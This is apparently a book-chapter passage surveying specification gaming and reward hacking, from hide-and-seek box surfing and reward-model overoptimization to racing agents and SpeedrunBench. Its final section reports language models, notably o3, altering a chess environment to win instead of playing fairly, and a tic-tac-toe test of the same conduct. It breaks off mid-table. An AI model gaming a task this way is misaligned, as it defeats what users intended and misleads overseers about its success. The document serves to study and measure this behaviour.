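The agents described so far trained on games that stayed the same. In hide-and-seek the opponents learn too, so a trick that works early in training may fail later, and the losing side then has to find a new one. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents against each other for hundreds of millions of games and noted roughly when each new strategy appeared. One of the last strategies depended on a flaw in the simulated world.

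One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an arena with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents can move, grab a nearby object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 steps. The seekers can't move and nobody scores during the first 40% of the game, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the boxes.

After that, every hider earns 1 point per step while the whole team is out of sight, and loses 1 point while a seeker can see any of them. The seekers' reward is the exact opposite. An agent that strays too far outside an 18-metre square loses 10 points. No part of the reward depends on touching a box or a ramp, but the teams learned to use both:

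| Stage | Who learned it | Strategy | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | Running away and chasing | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders | Building a fort from boxes and locking it | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers | Moving a ramp to the fort and jumping in | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders | Locking the ramps at the edge of the arena | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers | Riding on top of a box to the fort | About 380 million |
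| 6 | Hiders | Locking all the boxes as well | Later (no figure published) |

The totals are approximate. In another passage, Baker and colleagues report that the agents reached stage 4 after 132.3 million games, which took 34 hours. At that speed, 380 million games would take about four days.

### Riding on a box

Baker and colleagues expected stage 4 to be the last, because the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But the seekers learned to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it across the floor to the fort. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted the chasing and the forts but not the box riding.

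An agent can ride a box because the simulator lets agents move by applying a force to themselves, even when they aren't touching the ground. If an agent grabs the box under its feet and pushes itself forward, the box moves with it. Baker and colleagues call this box surfing.

The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their fort. Teams of one or two often ran out of time to do this, so the hiders' average reward kept falling even after they discovered the defence. Teams of three locked 36% more boxes than a single hider did.

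Box surfing earns the reward, since the seekers do find the hiders. But Baker and colleagues wanted skills that would make sense in the physical world, and they list surfing among the unwanted behaviours that exploit small inaccuracies in the environment. The seekers had played competently for a long time before they discovered it, so among cases where the timing is known, this is the clearest example of an exploit that appears late in training.

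Surfing took so long to appear partly because it offered little advantage until the hiders locked the ramps. Before then, a seeker could take a ramp straight to the fort. The seekers began searching for a replacement at about 110 million games and took another 270 million to find surfing.

OpenAI described some of the six strategies as ones "we did not know our environment supported". The agents also found other flaws, for which no dates were published. Before the researchers added the penalty for leaving the arena, hiders occasionally took a box and ran away with it endlessly. Packt Hub, a technology news site, also reports that hiders used a fault in the contact physics to remove ramps from the arena, and that seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

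### One attempt in 10,000

A simple calculation shows why long training turns up exploits that short training misses. Suppose that chance variation in an agent's play produces a certain exploit once in 10,000 attempts. The probability that n attempts include it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding an exploit, the chance of finding it at least once is 9.5% after 1,000 attempts, 63% after 10,000, and 99.995% after 100,000. A researcher who stops after 1,000 attempts will probably conclude that the game has no exploit.

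One success would matter little if the agent then forgot it, but training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. Suppose the exploit pays twice as much as honest play, and that in each round of training every behaviour grows in proportion to what it pays. The ratio of exploits to honest attempts then doubles every round:

| Rounds of training | Share of attempts that use the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
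| 5 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 13 | 45% |
| 14 | 62% |
| 17 | 93% |

A researcher who watched 100 attempts after round 5 would most likely see no exploit, yet 12 rounds later almost every attempt uses it, even though its growth rate never changed. *SimHack* (2026), a method for forecasting such takeovers in language models, starts from the same pattern, in which training rapidly amplifies rare exploits. It dates the onset of reward hacking to the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts use the exploit, which is round 14 in the invented example.

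Getting better at a game can also make an exploit easier to find. If a trick needs four moves in a row, and an agent playing at random makes each one a tenth of the time, it will complete the trick once in 10,000 attempts. An agent that has already learned the first two moves for another purpose will complete it once in 100. The seekers could already use ramps when they began to surf, which probably helped.

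### When more training finds nothing

The argument needs two conditions. First, the agent's exploration must be able to reach the exploit. If the probability of reaching it is zero, a billion attempts won't help, and an agent stuck in an early loop, like those in Bank Heist and Kangaroo, may hardly explore at all. In hide-and-seek, the agents reached all six stages when the walls and starting positions varied from game to game, but only two when there were no walls and everything was in a fixed place. Varied arenas probably include some where a trick is easy to find by chance.

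Language models also differ in what they discover. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers showed several models examples of cheating on a task, then trained them by reinforcement learning. The models began with a cheating rate near zero. Most of those with 7 or 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) learned to cheat within 100 training steps, and two of them peaked at 80 to 90%. Llama 3.1 8B also saw examples of cheating, but its rate stayed near zero.

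The second condition is that the exploit earns more reward than honest play. Baker and colleagues varied this, more or less by accident, in another game. Seekers tried to eat food in the middle of a room, and hiders lost points for every piece eaten. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, while the seekers were still immobile, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes.

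This trick took about 70 billion samples of play to appear when hiders lost points for being near a wall after the preparation phase. It took half as many samples without the penalty and twice as many when the penalty applied throughout the game. In that last case, the hiders learned a more awkward version, staying in the middle and pushing the seekers with a long box.

### Larger networks, finer control, longer training

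In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents do worse on the intended goal. They trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and the Atari shooting game Riverraid. They measured the true reward separately. As they increased the agents' parameter count by a factor of 100 to 10,000, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases, it dropped suddenly at a certain size.

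One of the sudden drops occurred where a side road joins a motorway. The goal was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks let their car merge, which slowed the others slightly, but larger networks stopped it on the side road. There were far more cars on the motorway, and they no longer had to brake, so the average speed rose even though the stopped car never finished its journey.

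Pan and colleagues also varied how precisely an agent could control a car. Finer control lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same. In Riverraid, an Atari game, they varied training time, using a proxy that penalised jerky flying too little. Both rewards rose at first, but the true reward fell with further training. The Atari proxies count as harmless in the tally of nine, which is based mainly on network size. A proxy can therefore pass that test and still fail with longer training.

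Another Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks did better on both rewards, because a plane that survives passes more checkpoints, which give points. Some agents, however, found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game's clock keeps running, so they survived without shooting.

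Pan and colleagues designed the proxies to be flawed, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. They also found that the proxy and the true reward were strongly and positively correlated in most cases, sometimes even in agents that gamed the proxy. A designer therefore can't rule out gaming by checking that the two usually agree.

### A formula for the rise and fall

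In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a smoother decline and fitted a formula to it. They worked with language models, which developers often train against a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, they used one large reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true one. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments to serve as proxies, then trained a language model to score well on a proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the true score.

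For reinforcement learning, the true score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in true score over the starting policy, and log is the natural logarithm. The distance d measures how far training has moved the policy. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely training has made each answer, averaged over the answers the trained policy gives. If a policy goes from using an exploit once in 10,000 attempts to using it every time, and otherwise plays as before, the KL divergence is log 10,000 ≈ 9.2 and d is about 3.

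The coefficient α sets how much true score the policy gains as it moves away from its starting point, and β sets how quickly those gains shrink and turn into losses. Gao and colleagues link α to random errors in the proxy, which waste some of the optimization. They link β mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true once the answers are very long.

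At the peak the slope of the curve is zero:

α − β log d − β = 0, so d = e^(α/β − 1)

The true score there is β times d. The whole gain has disappeared when α = β log d, which happens at e ≈ 2.72 times the peak distance. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the curve runs as follows:

| Distance d | KL divergence | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.48 (the peak) | 20 | 1.79 |
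| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.18 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

In these experiments, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to training time. If that holds for the whole run, a policy trained for 2.72 times as long as the best stopping point performs no better than it did at the start.

The peak comes later with a better proxy. With larger reward models, α stayed about the same and β fell. In the invented example, cutting β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 4.48 to 10.3 and raises the best gain from 1.79 to 3.1.

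The size of the policy mattered much less. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, whereas Pan and colleagues saw thresholds. Two sizes are too few to show whether a threshold exists, and *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a size threshold for reward hacking in language models in one environment.

The formula also describes a gradual decline, so it could not have predicted a sudden drop like the one on the motorway. Gao and colleagues warn that it may no longer hold once models can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

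### Tests since 2022

The curve has held up fairly well, though its exact shape is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to methods that train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The curve fitted well, but so did a simpler parabola in d. *RePO* (2025) got a good fit for another such method after replacing d with a different measure of how far training had gone.

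*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment at a larger scale. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true scores, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak true score grew roughly with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two.

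More data therefore helps slowly. Multiplying M by 500, as in this experiment, raises √(log M) by only about 40%. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the distance a policy can usefully move, measured in KL divergence, also grows with log M, so doubling the data adds only about 0.7 to it. They picked the best of up to 8,192 answers according to the proxy, or gave more weight to answers it scored highly. They did not run full reinforcement learning, and they name policy training as a next step.

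Reports from training runs show the same gap between reward and accuracy without fitting a formula. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a language model's training reward reached about 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers to new questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a model to answer questions about charts but rewarded only the format of its answers. Its reward rose to 4.7 times the earlier level, while its accuracy rose to only 1.1 times.

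### Why the true score turns, and when to stop

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain the turning point with geometry. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight, and treat those numbers as the coordinates of a point. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat sides. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

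A walker wants to go north but follows a compass that points north-east. In an open field, they get 71 metres further north for every 100 metres they walk. Then they reach a fence that runs east-south-east. Walking 100 metres along it still takes them 38 metres in the compass direction, but it also takes them 38 metres south. The compass is the proxy, and the fence is one of the flat sides, where the policy already does something always or never and so can't go further that way.

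Whether the true score falls depends on the angle between the two rewards and on the sides that training runs into. Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, with randomly drawn rewards. The true score rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

Their remedy is to stop training early, by a rule that requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop as soon as

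(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's direction)

The walker's compass direction has length 1. If they know the compass is off by at most 45 degrees, the threshold is sin 45° ≈ 0.71. Walking across the open field gives a gain of 1 per metre, but following the fence gives only 0.38, so they stop at the fence. If they wrongly believe the error is at most 20 degrees, the threshold is 0.34, and they follow the fence south.

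With a correct limit, the rule prevented the fall in every experiment, as the theory requires. But it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops training as soon as any possible true reward within the angle could begin to fall, even though most of the others would have kept improving. If the walker had wanted to go east, every 100 metres walked along the fence would have taken them 92 metres closer. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The rule also needs the policy's position in the space of behaviours, which takes a lot of computation to estimate in a large game.

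Developers of language models often use a gentler limit, a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the starting policy. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty worked like early stopping. The true score leveled off sooner but was no higher at any given KL divergence.

It is hard to choose when to stop training without an independent measurement. *EvalStop* (2026) compared several stopping rules for language-model training jobs. Stopping every job at a fixed point also stopped 64.5% of the healthy ones. Waiting for the training loss, the error that training reduces, to level off caught only 38.3% of the jobs that were gaming their reward. A rule based on separate evaluations stopped 1.5% of healthy jobs, and 98.3% of the jobs it stopped were gaming their reward.

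### When a proxy cannot be gamed

Early stopping would be unnecessary if the proxy could never lead training astray. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when that is possible. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some pair of policies, π and π′, satisfies

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ is the expected return under the proxy reward, and J₂ is the expected return under the true reward. The two rewards are unhackable if no such pair exists.

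In their example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2 points together. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either always or never cleans a given room. Under that condition, ignoring the kitchen never reverses the true order of two plans.

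Even this proxy fails if the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, on a random half of all days, averages 0.5 under both rewards. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, gets 0 from the proxy and 1 from the true reward, so the proxy ranks the two robots in the wrong order.

The main theorem generalises this. If the set of policies includes every small variation of some policy, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action, but nothing else about how the game works.

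The proof is short if policies may flip a coin at the start of a game and stick to the result. Suppose the rewards never disagree, so that one policy is best under both and another is worst under both. A mixture that plays the best policy with some probability and the worst otherwise can produce any score in between. Suppose also that some policy scores as well as the 60% mixture, which plays the best policy 60% of the time, under the proxy, but only as well as the 40% mixture under the true reward. The 50% mixture then scores lower than this policy under the proxy and higher under the true reward, which contradicts the assumption that the rewards never disagree. Every policy must therefore match the same mixture under both rewards, which makes the two rankings identical.

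Considering only policies that score near the proxy's maximum does not help, because these still include small variations of one another. The result is more encouraging for a finite set of policies, such as ten saved versions of an agent, or all the policies that never act at random in a finite game. If at least two of them behave differently, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from it without reversing any pair. The theorem does not establish whether the game's score is such a proxy.

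Sometimes it hardly matters in practice that a proxy ranks two behaviors in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing robot that solves climate change instead, which would score badly on clean dishes and very well on human welfare. That possibility makes the proxy hackable, but a robot in training is very unlikely to discover it.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition that starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and reward hacking occurs only when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. If the base is the starting policy on Gao and colleagues' curve, hacking begins only at 2.72 times the distance at which true reward peaks, where the entire gain has been lost, so a policy that has lost half of its best gain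 would not count.

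## Agents that are asked for a speedrun

In most of the earlier cases, the designers wanted something their score did not measure. But someone who asks for a speedrun usually wants the lowest time, so a strange shortcut may be what they hoped for.

Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind describe two ways of looking at such surprises. A researcher developing a learning algorithm wants agents that achieve whatever objective they are given, and uses a game to test whether the algorithm can solve hard tasks. To that researcher, an agent that finds a loophole is a good sign. Someone who needs the Lego bricks stacked cares about the outcome, so they see the same loophole as a fault and look for its cause in the task rather than the algorithm. The conflict grows as algorithms improve, because a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole in a slightly misspecified task that a weaker algorithm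 would miss.

AlphaGo's Move 37 is welcome on either view, because AlphaGo's target, winning the game, was also what its makers wanted.

Checking for software bugs is a poor test for specification gaming, because whether a trick counts still depends on what the designer wanted. The Q\*bert agent that lured enemies off the pyramid used no bug, but it didn't play the way anyone wanted. A zero-star run of Super Mario 64 relies on a glitch, which its category is meant for. Checking whether a trick works elsewhere is a better test, but whoever sets the task still decides whether it has to. AlphaGo could have played Move 37 on an ordinary wooden board, whereas box surfing works only in a simulator with the right flaw. The code-execution trick in Super Mario Bros. also works only in one version of one game, but the people who found it were looking for a trick like that.

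The same button presses can set a record in one speedrun category and break the rules of another, so nobody can judge a run by studying the play alone. Runners write down the rules of each category, and anyone can check a recording against them, so the verdict isn't arbitrary. The hard cases involve wishes that nobody thought to write down, or that people form only after seeing the result, as the makers of Tribes did with downhill sliding.

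### Trackmania, where the clock is the goal

In the racing game Trackmania, players drive from a start through a fixed number of checkpoints to a finish as fast as they can. Linesight is an open-source project that trains agents to play Trackmania Nations Forever, an older game in the series. Hall of Dreams' *Trackmania I*, a history of Trackmania agents up to early 2024, describes how Linesight works. The agent receives the screen as a greyscale image of 160 by 120 pixels. Its reward is the distance it travels along a reference line over the next seven seconds.

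That is still a proxy for a low finishing time, though a close one. It could fail when a manoeuvre loses ground at first and takes more than seven seconds to regain it, because the reward would include the loss but not the gain.

Linesight chose a hard test, a one-minute map called ESL-Hockolicious on which players had been improving their times since 2008. The agent trained for 80 hours with the game running at nine times its normal speed, the equivalent of a month of continuous play. It finished in 54.06 seconds, which human players first achieved when the map was six years old. That would have tied for 20th place among runs without shortcuts. Linesight now reports that its agent has beaten ten of twelve world records in the game's official campaign. The project classes all its runs as tool-assisted and forbids users to submit them to the official leaderboards.

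An agent's times also depend on what it can observe. Hall of Dreams describes a student project by Laurens Neinders that began with an agent that sensed only its distance from the edges of the road. When he gave it information about the shape of the track ahead, its time on a test track fell from 44.4 to 38.4 seconds. That was close to an average player's 37.0 seconds but slower than the best human time of 34.3.

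Some of the tricks these agents use came from people. One is the neo-slide, in which the driver keeps momentum through a corner by steering fully, releasing for a split second, then steering again while braking. A programmer known as Yosh realised that his agent had almost certainly done this by accident during hundreds of hours of practice. But a badly executed neo-slide is slower than none at all, so the agent had no incentive to repeat it.

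Yosh therefore added a large reward for neo-slides, whether or not they helped. According to The Autopian's *How a YouTuber Spent Years Teaching AI How to Beat Him*, the agent snaked back and forth down the straights to maximise its reward. This was specification gaming, but it did no lasting harm. Yosh removed the bonus once the agent had mastered the slide, and the agent gradually stopped sliding where it didn't save time.

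Yosh called the result unbeatable. Players quickly found shortcuts on all three maps he had used, which had no checkpoints between start and finish. A professional known as Wirtual took more than ten hours to beat the agent's time of 29.00 seconds by 0.02 seconds without a shortcut. The next day, the Linesight project announced a time half a second faster than either time.

*Engineered rewards (speedslide, neoslide)* describes experiments, run with a modified copy of the Linesight code, that also explicitly reward the agent for speedslides (which save time only at high speed) and neo-slides. An agent that performs a famous trick therefore may not have discovered it on its own.

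### Gran Turismo, where a fast lap was not enough

A race against other people involves goals that a clock doesn't measure. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) trained an agent called Gran Turismo Sophy to race in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. The agent received a map of roughly the next six seconds of track and exact data about its own car and those nearby. Ten times a second, it chose how to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake.

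The basic reward was the distance gained along the centre line of the track, which needed correcting even for a car driving alone. Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022) shows that without a penalty for leaving the track, the agent cut corners on the Circuit de la Sarthe. Its laps were faster, but the game would have added a penalty of 28 seconds. The team therefore stopped the progress reward whenever the car was off course and added a penalty that rose with its speed. On another track, Lago Maggiore, Wurman and colleagues found that leaving out the penalty made laps slower and less often legal, so the penalty may also have helped the agent learn.

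With these corrections, the agent beat three of the world's best players in time trials in July 2021, by 0.2 to 1.8 seconds a lap. It had trained for more than 45,000 hours of driving on Lago Maggiore. One of the players, Igor Fraga, said it carried more speed into corners on a line that human drivers had never realised was possible. Another, Valerio Gallo, improved his best lap by almost 0.3 seconds after seeing the agent drive. Like Move 37, the new lines came from an agent pursuing a target that matched what its makers wanted.

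In races against other cars, an agent rewarded only for progress learned to follow a fast opponent, since overtaking risked a crash. The researchers added a bonus for every metre it gained on a nearby car and an equal penalty for every metre it lost. Without the penalty, the agent could have earned the bonus repeatedly by dropping back and overtaking the same car, like the bicycle agent that earned reward by riding in circles.

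Collisions were the hardest part to specify. In racing, officials called stewards decide who caused a crash and whether it deserves a penalty. The rules are ambiguous, and the game told the agent only that two cars had touched. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes what happened as the team tried different penalties:

| Penalty | How the agent drove |
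|---|---|
| For every collision, in early versions | Sometimes too cautiously, braking near other cars and giving way |
| Very large, for every collision | Pulled over, waited for everyone to pass, then drove alone |
| Only for collisions that a hand-written rule blamed on the agent | Found ways to hit opponents that the rule did not cover |
| Small for every collision, with more for rear-end crashes and other clear faults | Raced closely, with few infractions |

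The team first wanted to train a program to assign blame, but it had too few labelled examples, so it wrote rules after talking to stewards. The agents found loopholes in every version of the rules. Just over a week before the first event against top players, test drivers reported that the agents were pushing cars out of the way and would be thrown out for poor sportsmanship. The team changed the penalties and trained new agents in the remaining time.

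The final rule punishes the agent for some crashes that are not its fault, so it describes good conduct less accurately than the rules that tried to assign blame. But it left the agent no way to collide without a penalty. It also no longer made the agent timid, which Sony AI attributes to better driving skills and a better mix of training opponents. Agents that had practised only against the game's slow drivers caused many collisions. Those that had practised against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars and were not competitive.

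Wurman and colleagues saved thousands of policies during training and chose which agent would race by filtering them on lap times and collisions, not on reward. A committee then studied plots and videos of the best ones, and test drivers gave their opinions. The human team won the first event by 86 points to 70, and the agents won the rematch in October 2021 by 104 to 52.

### Language models play for time

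*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with a speedrunning track for AI agents. The agents must defeat the first gym leader, an early boss, in the role-playing game Pokémon Emerald. The organisers' top human runner reached this gym in 18 minutes, and average players took 1 hour 22 minutes. The organisers' best agent, based on the language model Gemini 3 Flash, averaged about 2 hours 24 minutes. Its harness, the software around the model, found paths, condensed the model's notes and called on specialised helpers for battles. Without an elaborate harness, no model made more than trivial progress.

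The mathematical description of the task gives 1 point for each milestone and sets the discount factor to 1. An agent that finishes in 20 hours scores as much as one that finishes in 18 minutes, so the points don't reward speed. The contest therefore uses completion time to rank the agents that finish the route.

*SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test that uses nine games. Three are platform games (Super Mario Bros., Super Mario Land and SuperTux), two are role-playing games (Pokémon and Tuxemon) and two are racing games (Mario Kart 64 and SuperTuxKart). The other two are the maze game Astray and the strategy game Civilization. The tasks are short, such as finishing the first level or winning the first badge. SuperTux, Tuxemon and SuperTuxKart are open-source games that resemble the famous ones but are less likely to appear in a model's training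 data.

In the online setting, the model receives the current picture and chooses the next action or a short series of actions. In both offline settings, it writes a complete list of inputs from start to goal, much as the author of a tool-assisted speedrun does. The game replays the list and reports how many frames the run took or, if it didn't reach the goal, how far it got. The model then revises the list, usually for 200 turns. It starts with a slow but working run in one offline setting and with nothing in the other.

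No model matched a human record under the standard conditions, and the best one took more than twice the record time on average. In the online setting, Claude Opus 5 needed 160,021 frames, or about 45 minutes of play, to win the first Pokémon badge. GPT-5.6 Sol needed 283,474 and Grok 4.6 needed 477,140. The human record is about 40,435 frames.

The records come from different speedrun categories, so the comparison is uneven. The Pokémon record is from a glitchless run, while the Mario Kart 64 record uses a shortcut that skips most of the track. Human runners already knew that shortcut, but no model took it, even though the models were asked for the lowest time and scored only on their time to the goal.

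### From 200 attempts to 40,000

In the offline SuperTux tests, the starting point strongly affected the search. Fujinuma and colleagues gave seven models a slow run of 9,498 frames, which GPT-5.6 Sol had produced in the online setting. After 200 turns, their best runs took between 8,412 and 9,428 frames. Five of six models that started with nothing finished the level, in 1,918 to 2,432 frames.

The slow run probably held the models back because a list of inputs is fragile. If Mario or his open-source counterpart jumps earlier, he will be in a different place for every later button press. A large change to a working run will usually break it, so a small change that saves a few frames looks better. A model that starts without a run has to plan its own route.

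The researchers then repeated the test with the slow run but let each model try out as many as 200 lists per turn before it submitted one. The table gives the frames needed for four models:

| Model | Slow run, no scorer | No starting run, no scorer | Slow run, with scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9,428 | 1,918 | 1,847 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9,123 | 1,980 | 2,009 |
| Kimi K3 | 9,280 | 2,432 | 1,930 |
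| GLM 5.2 | 8,887 | Did not finish | 2,228 |

With the scorer, all four models stopped using the slow route. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within 7% of the human record, about two seconds behind. In Super Mario Land, GLM 5.2 cut its time from 5,643 frames to 2,314, within 3% of the record, after trying about 220,000 lists in 114 hours.

If a model can call the scorer 200 times a turn, it can make up to 40,000 scored attempts in 200 turns, compared with 200 in the original test. By the calculation used for hide-and-seek, a trick that turns up once in 10,000 independent attempts has a 2% chance of appearing in 200 attempts and a 98% chance in 40,000. A language model's attempts are not independent, since it learns from earlier ones, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much difference the extra attempts can make.

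In this test, extra attempts mattered more than the choice of model. Each model's run was four to five times faster with the scorer, while the slowest of the four runs with the scorer took only 21% longer than the fastest. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash did slightly better with no starting run and no scorer than with the slow run and the scorer, so extra attempts were not the only way to get a faster run.

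The same reasoning applies to tests of whether a model will find exploits. A model that finds none in 200 scored attempts may still find one when a user lets it make 40,000. Withholding the scorer may not prevent this if the model can run the game itself. In one version of the Astray test, the researchers withheld the scorer but left the game available, so agents could load the maze and simulate it.

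More turns alone did little to improve runs in the longer games. No model improved on its starting run in Pokémon by more than 1%. In Tuxemon, GLM 5.3 and Grok 4.6 improved on theirs by 6.9% and 5.9%, but four of the ten models never submitted a list that reached the goal. Models that did well in one of these two games did not generally do well in both, so results on a famous game poorly predict results on an unfamiliar one.

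Models can also improve runs that are already very good. GPT-5.6 Sol started with a 2003 tool-assisted run of the whole of Super Mario Bros. and saved three frames in 200 turns. That run was no longer the best known, so this was not a new record. In a second experiment, combining two near-optimal runs saved 26 frames over the faster one.

### Celeste's spike jump

An agent can't discover a trick that its controls don't allow, however many attempts it makes. Cook and colleagues explored this with the spike jump, a basic speedrunning technique in the platform game Celeste and its predecessor, Celeste Classic. Spikes kill the player only when the player is moving towards them, so a runner can jump up through a row of spikes from below and touch the floor beneath them. This restores the character's mid-air dash, and the runner jumps again and dashes across.

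The experiment used a training version of Celeste Classic, reset to the start of the spike-jump level before each attempt. A program generated random lists of inputs, replayed them with a tool made for tool-assisted speedruns, and scored the results. Without any learning, it rediscovered the spike jump after a short series of runs. The program changed its inputs only on every fifth frame, so the trick evidently doesn't require perfect timing.

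Random button presses can find the trick, but ordinary game-playing agents miss others like it, partly because researchers often restrict the available actions to sensible moves. Some programs for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban ignore the player character and plan only how the boxes move, so they could never find a trick that depends on how the character walks. Researchers also rebuild games in simplified form. Agents in the Pac-Man competitions could not reach the famous broken final screen of the original because they were playing a researcher's copy.

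Agents may also act too rarely. A well-known AI competition based on Super Mario Bros. let agents make only 25 decisions a second, less than half the game's frame rate, so they could not perform a trick that depends on one exact frame. How much this matters depends on the game. Wurman and colleagues tried rates of up to 60 decisions a second in Gran Turismo and found no substantial benefit above ten.

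Cook and colleagues point out that rediscovering a known glitch is much easier than finding a new one. They had chosen a level where the spike jump was the solution, and they knew what success would look like. A search for a different way across the spikes would have to exclude the spike jump, which is difficult because a player can perform it with many timings and with useless button presses mixed in. They suggest keeping only runs faster than the spike jump, or building levels that nobody yet knows how to complete.

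## Language models told to win a game

The program that rediscovered the spike jump had only random inputs and a score for each attempt. A language model has already been trained on text about most well-known games, including their rules and often their exploits. When someone asks it to win, it hasn't been trained on that particular task, so if it meets the request in a way the person didn't intend, that behavior comes from earlier training on other tasks.

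A language model can also often explain what the person who wrote the sentence meant. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by an organisation that tests AI models, contrasts this with CoastRunners. The boat agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to be played, so it could not have known that it was gaming the score. Researchers can ask whether a language model acted against an intention it could state.

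### A chess engine that no model could beat

Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested this with chess in *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025). They gave each model access to the computer system that ran the game and a prompt that began "Your task is to win against a powerful chess engine". None of the models could beat the engine, Stockfish, by fair play, so a model could either play and lose or alter the game.

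OpenAI's o3 altered the game or tried to in 88% of runs, and the company's earlier o1-preview in 36%. Both are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7, from Anthropic, never did. These rates come from *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, whose authors reran the experiment with Palisade's software. They added different sentences to the prompt and had another language model classify each run:

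| Sentence added | o3 tried to alter the game | o3 only planned or hinted at it | o1-preview tried | o1-preview only planned or hinted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 10% | 16% | 22% |
| A request to win at all costs | 76% | 22% | 41% | 39% |
| A request not to modify the board | 25% | 40% | 4% | 13% |
| A request not to manipulate the environment | 16% | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| A request not to cheat | 12% | 24% | 0% | 0% |

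A simple request not to cheat stopped most of o3's attempts, so much of the behaviour depended on the lack of such a request in the original prompt. Even with the request, o3 still tried to cheat in about one run in eight. The request that mentioned only the board was the least effective, much as a speedrun category that bans one glitch leaves the others open.

None of the three Claude models in the rerun tried this unless the prompt asked for a win at all costs. With that prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried it in only 4% of runs. Claude Opus 4 planned or hinted at it in 27% of runs but never tried it, even when the researchers allowed it 100 steps instead of 20.

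### A lost game of tic-tac-toe

In *Winning at All Cost*, Malmqvist (2025) reduced the test to a single question. The prompt described a game of tic-tac-toe in progress, the computer system running it and the available actions, and the model answered with the action it would take. No real game existed, so the study measured what models said they would do, not whether they could carry out an exploit.

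The model played X and had the next move, but O already held the centre and both upper corners. O was therefore one square away from completing either diagonal, and X could block only one of them. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each model chose to alter the game:

| What the prompt told the model about itself | o1 | o3-mini | r1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| It aims to win | 0% | 6% | 0% |
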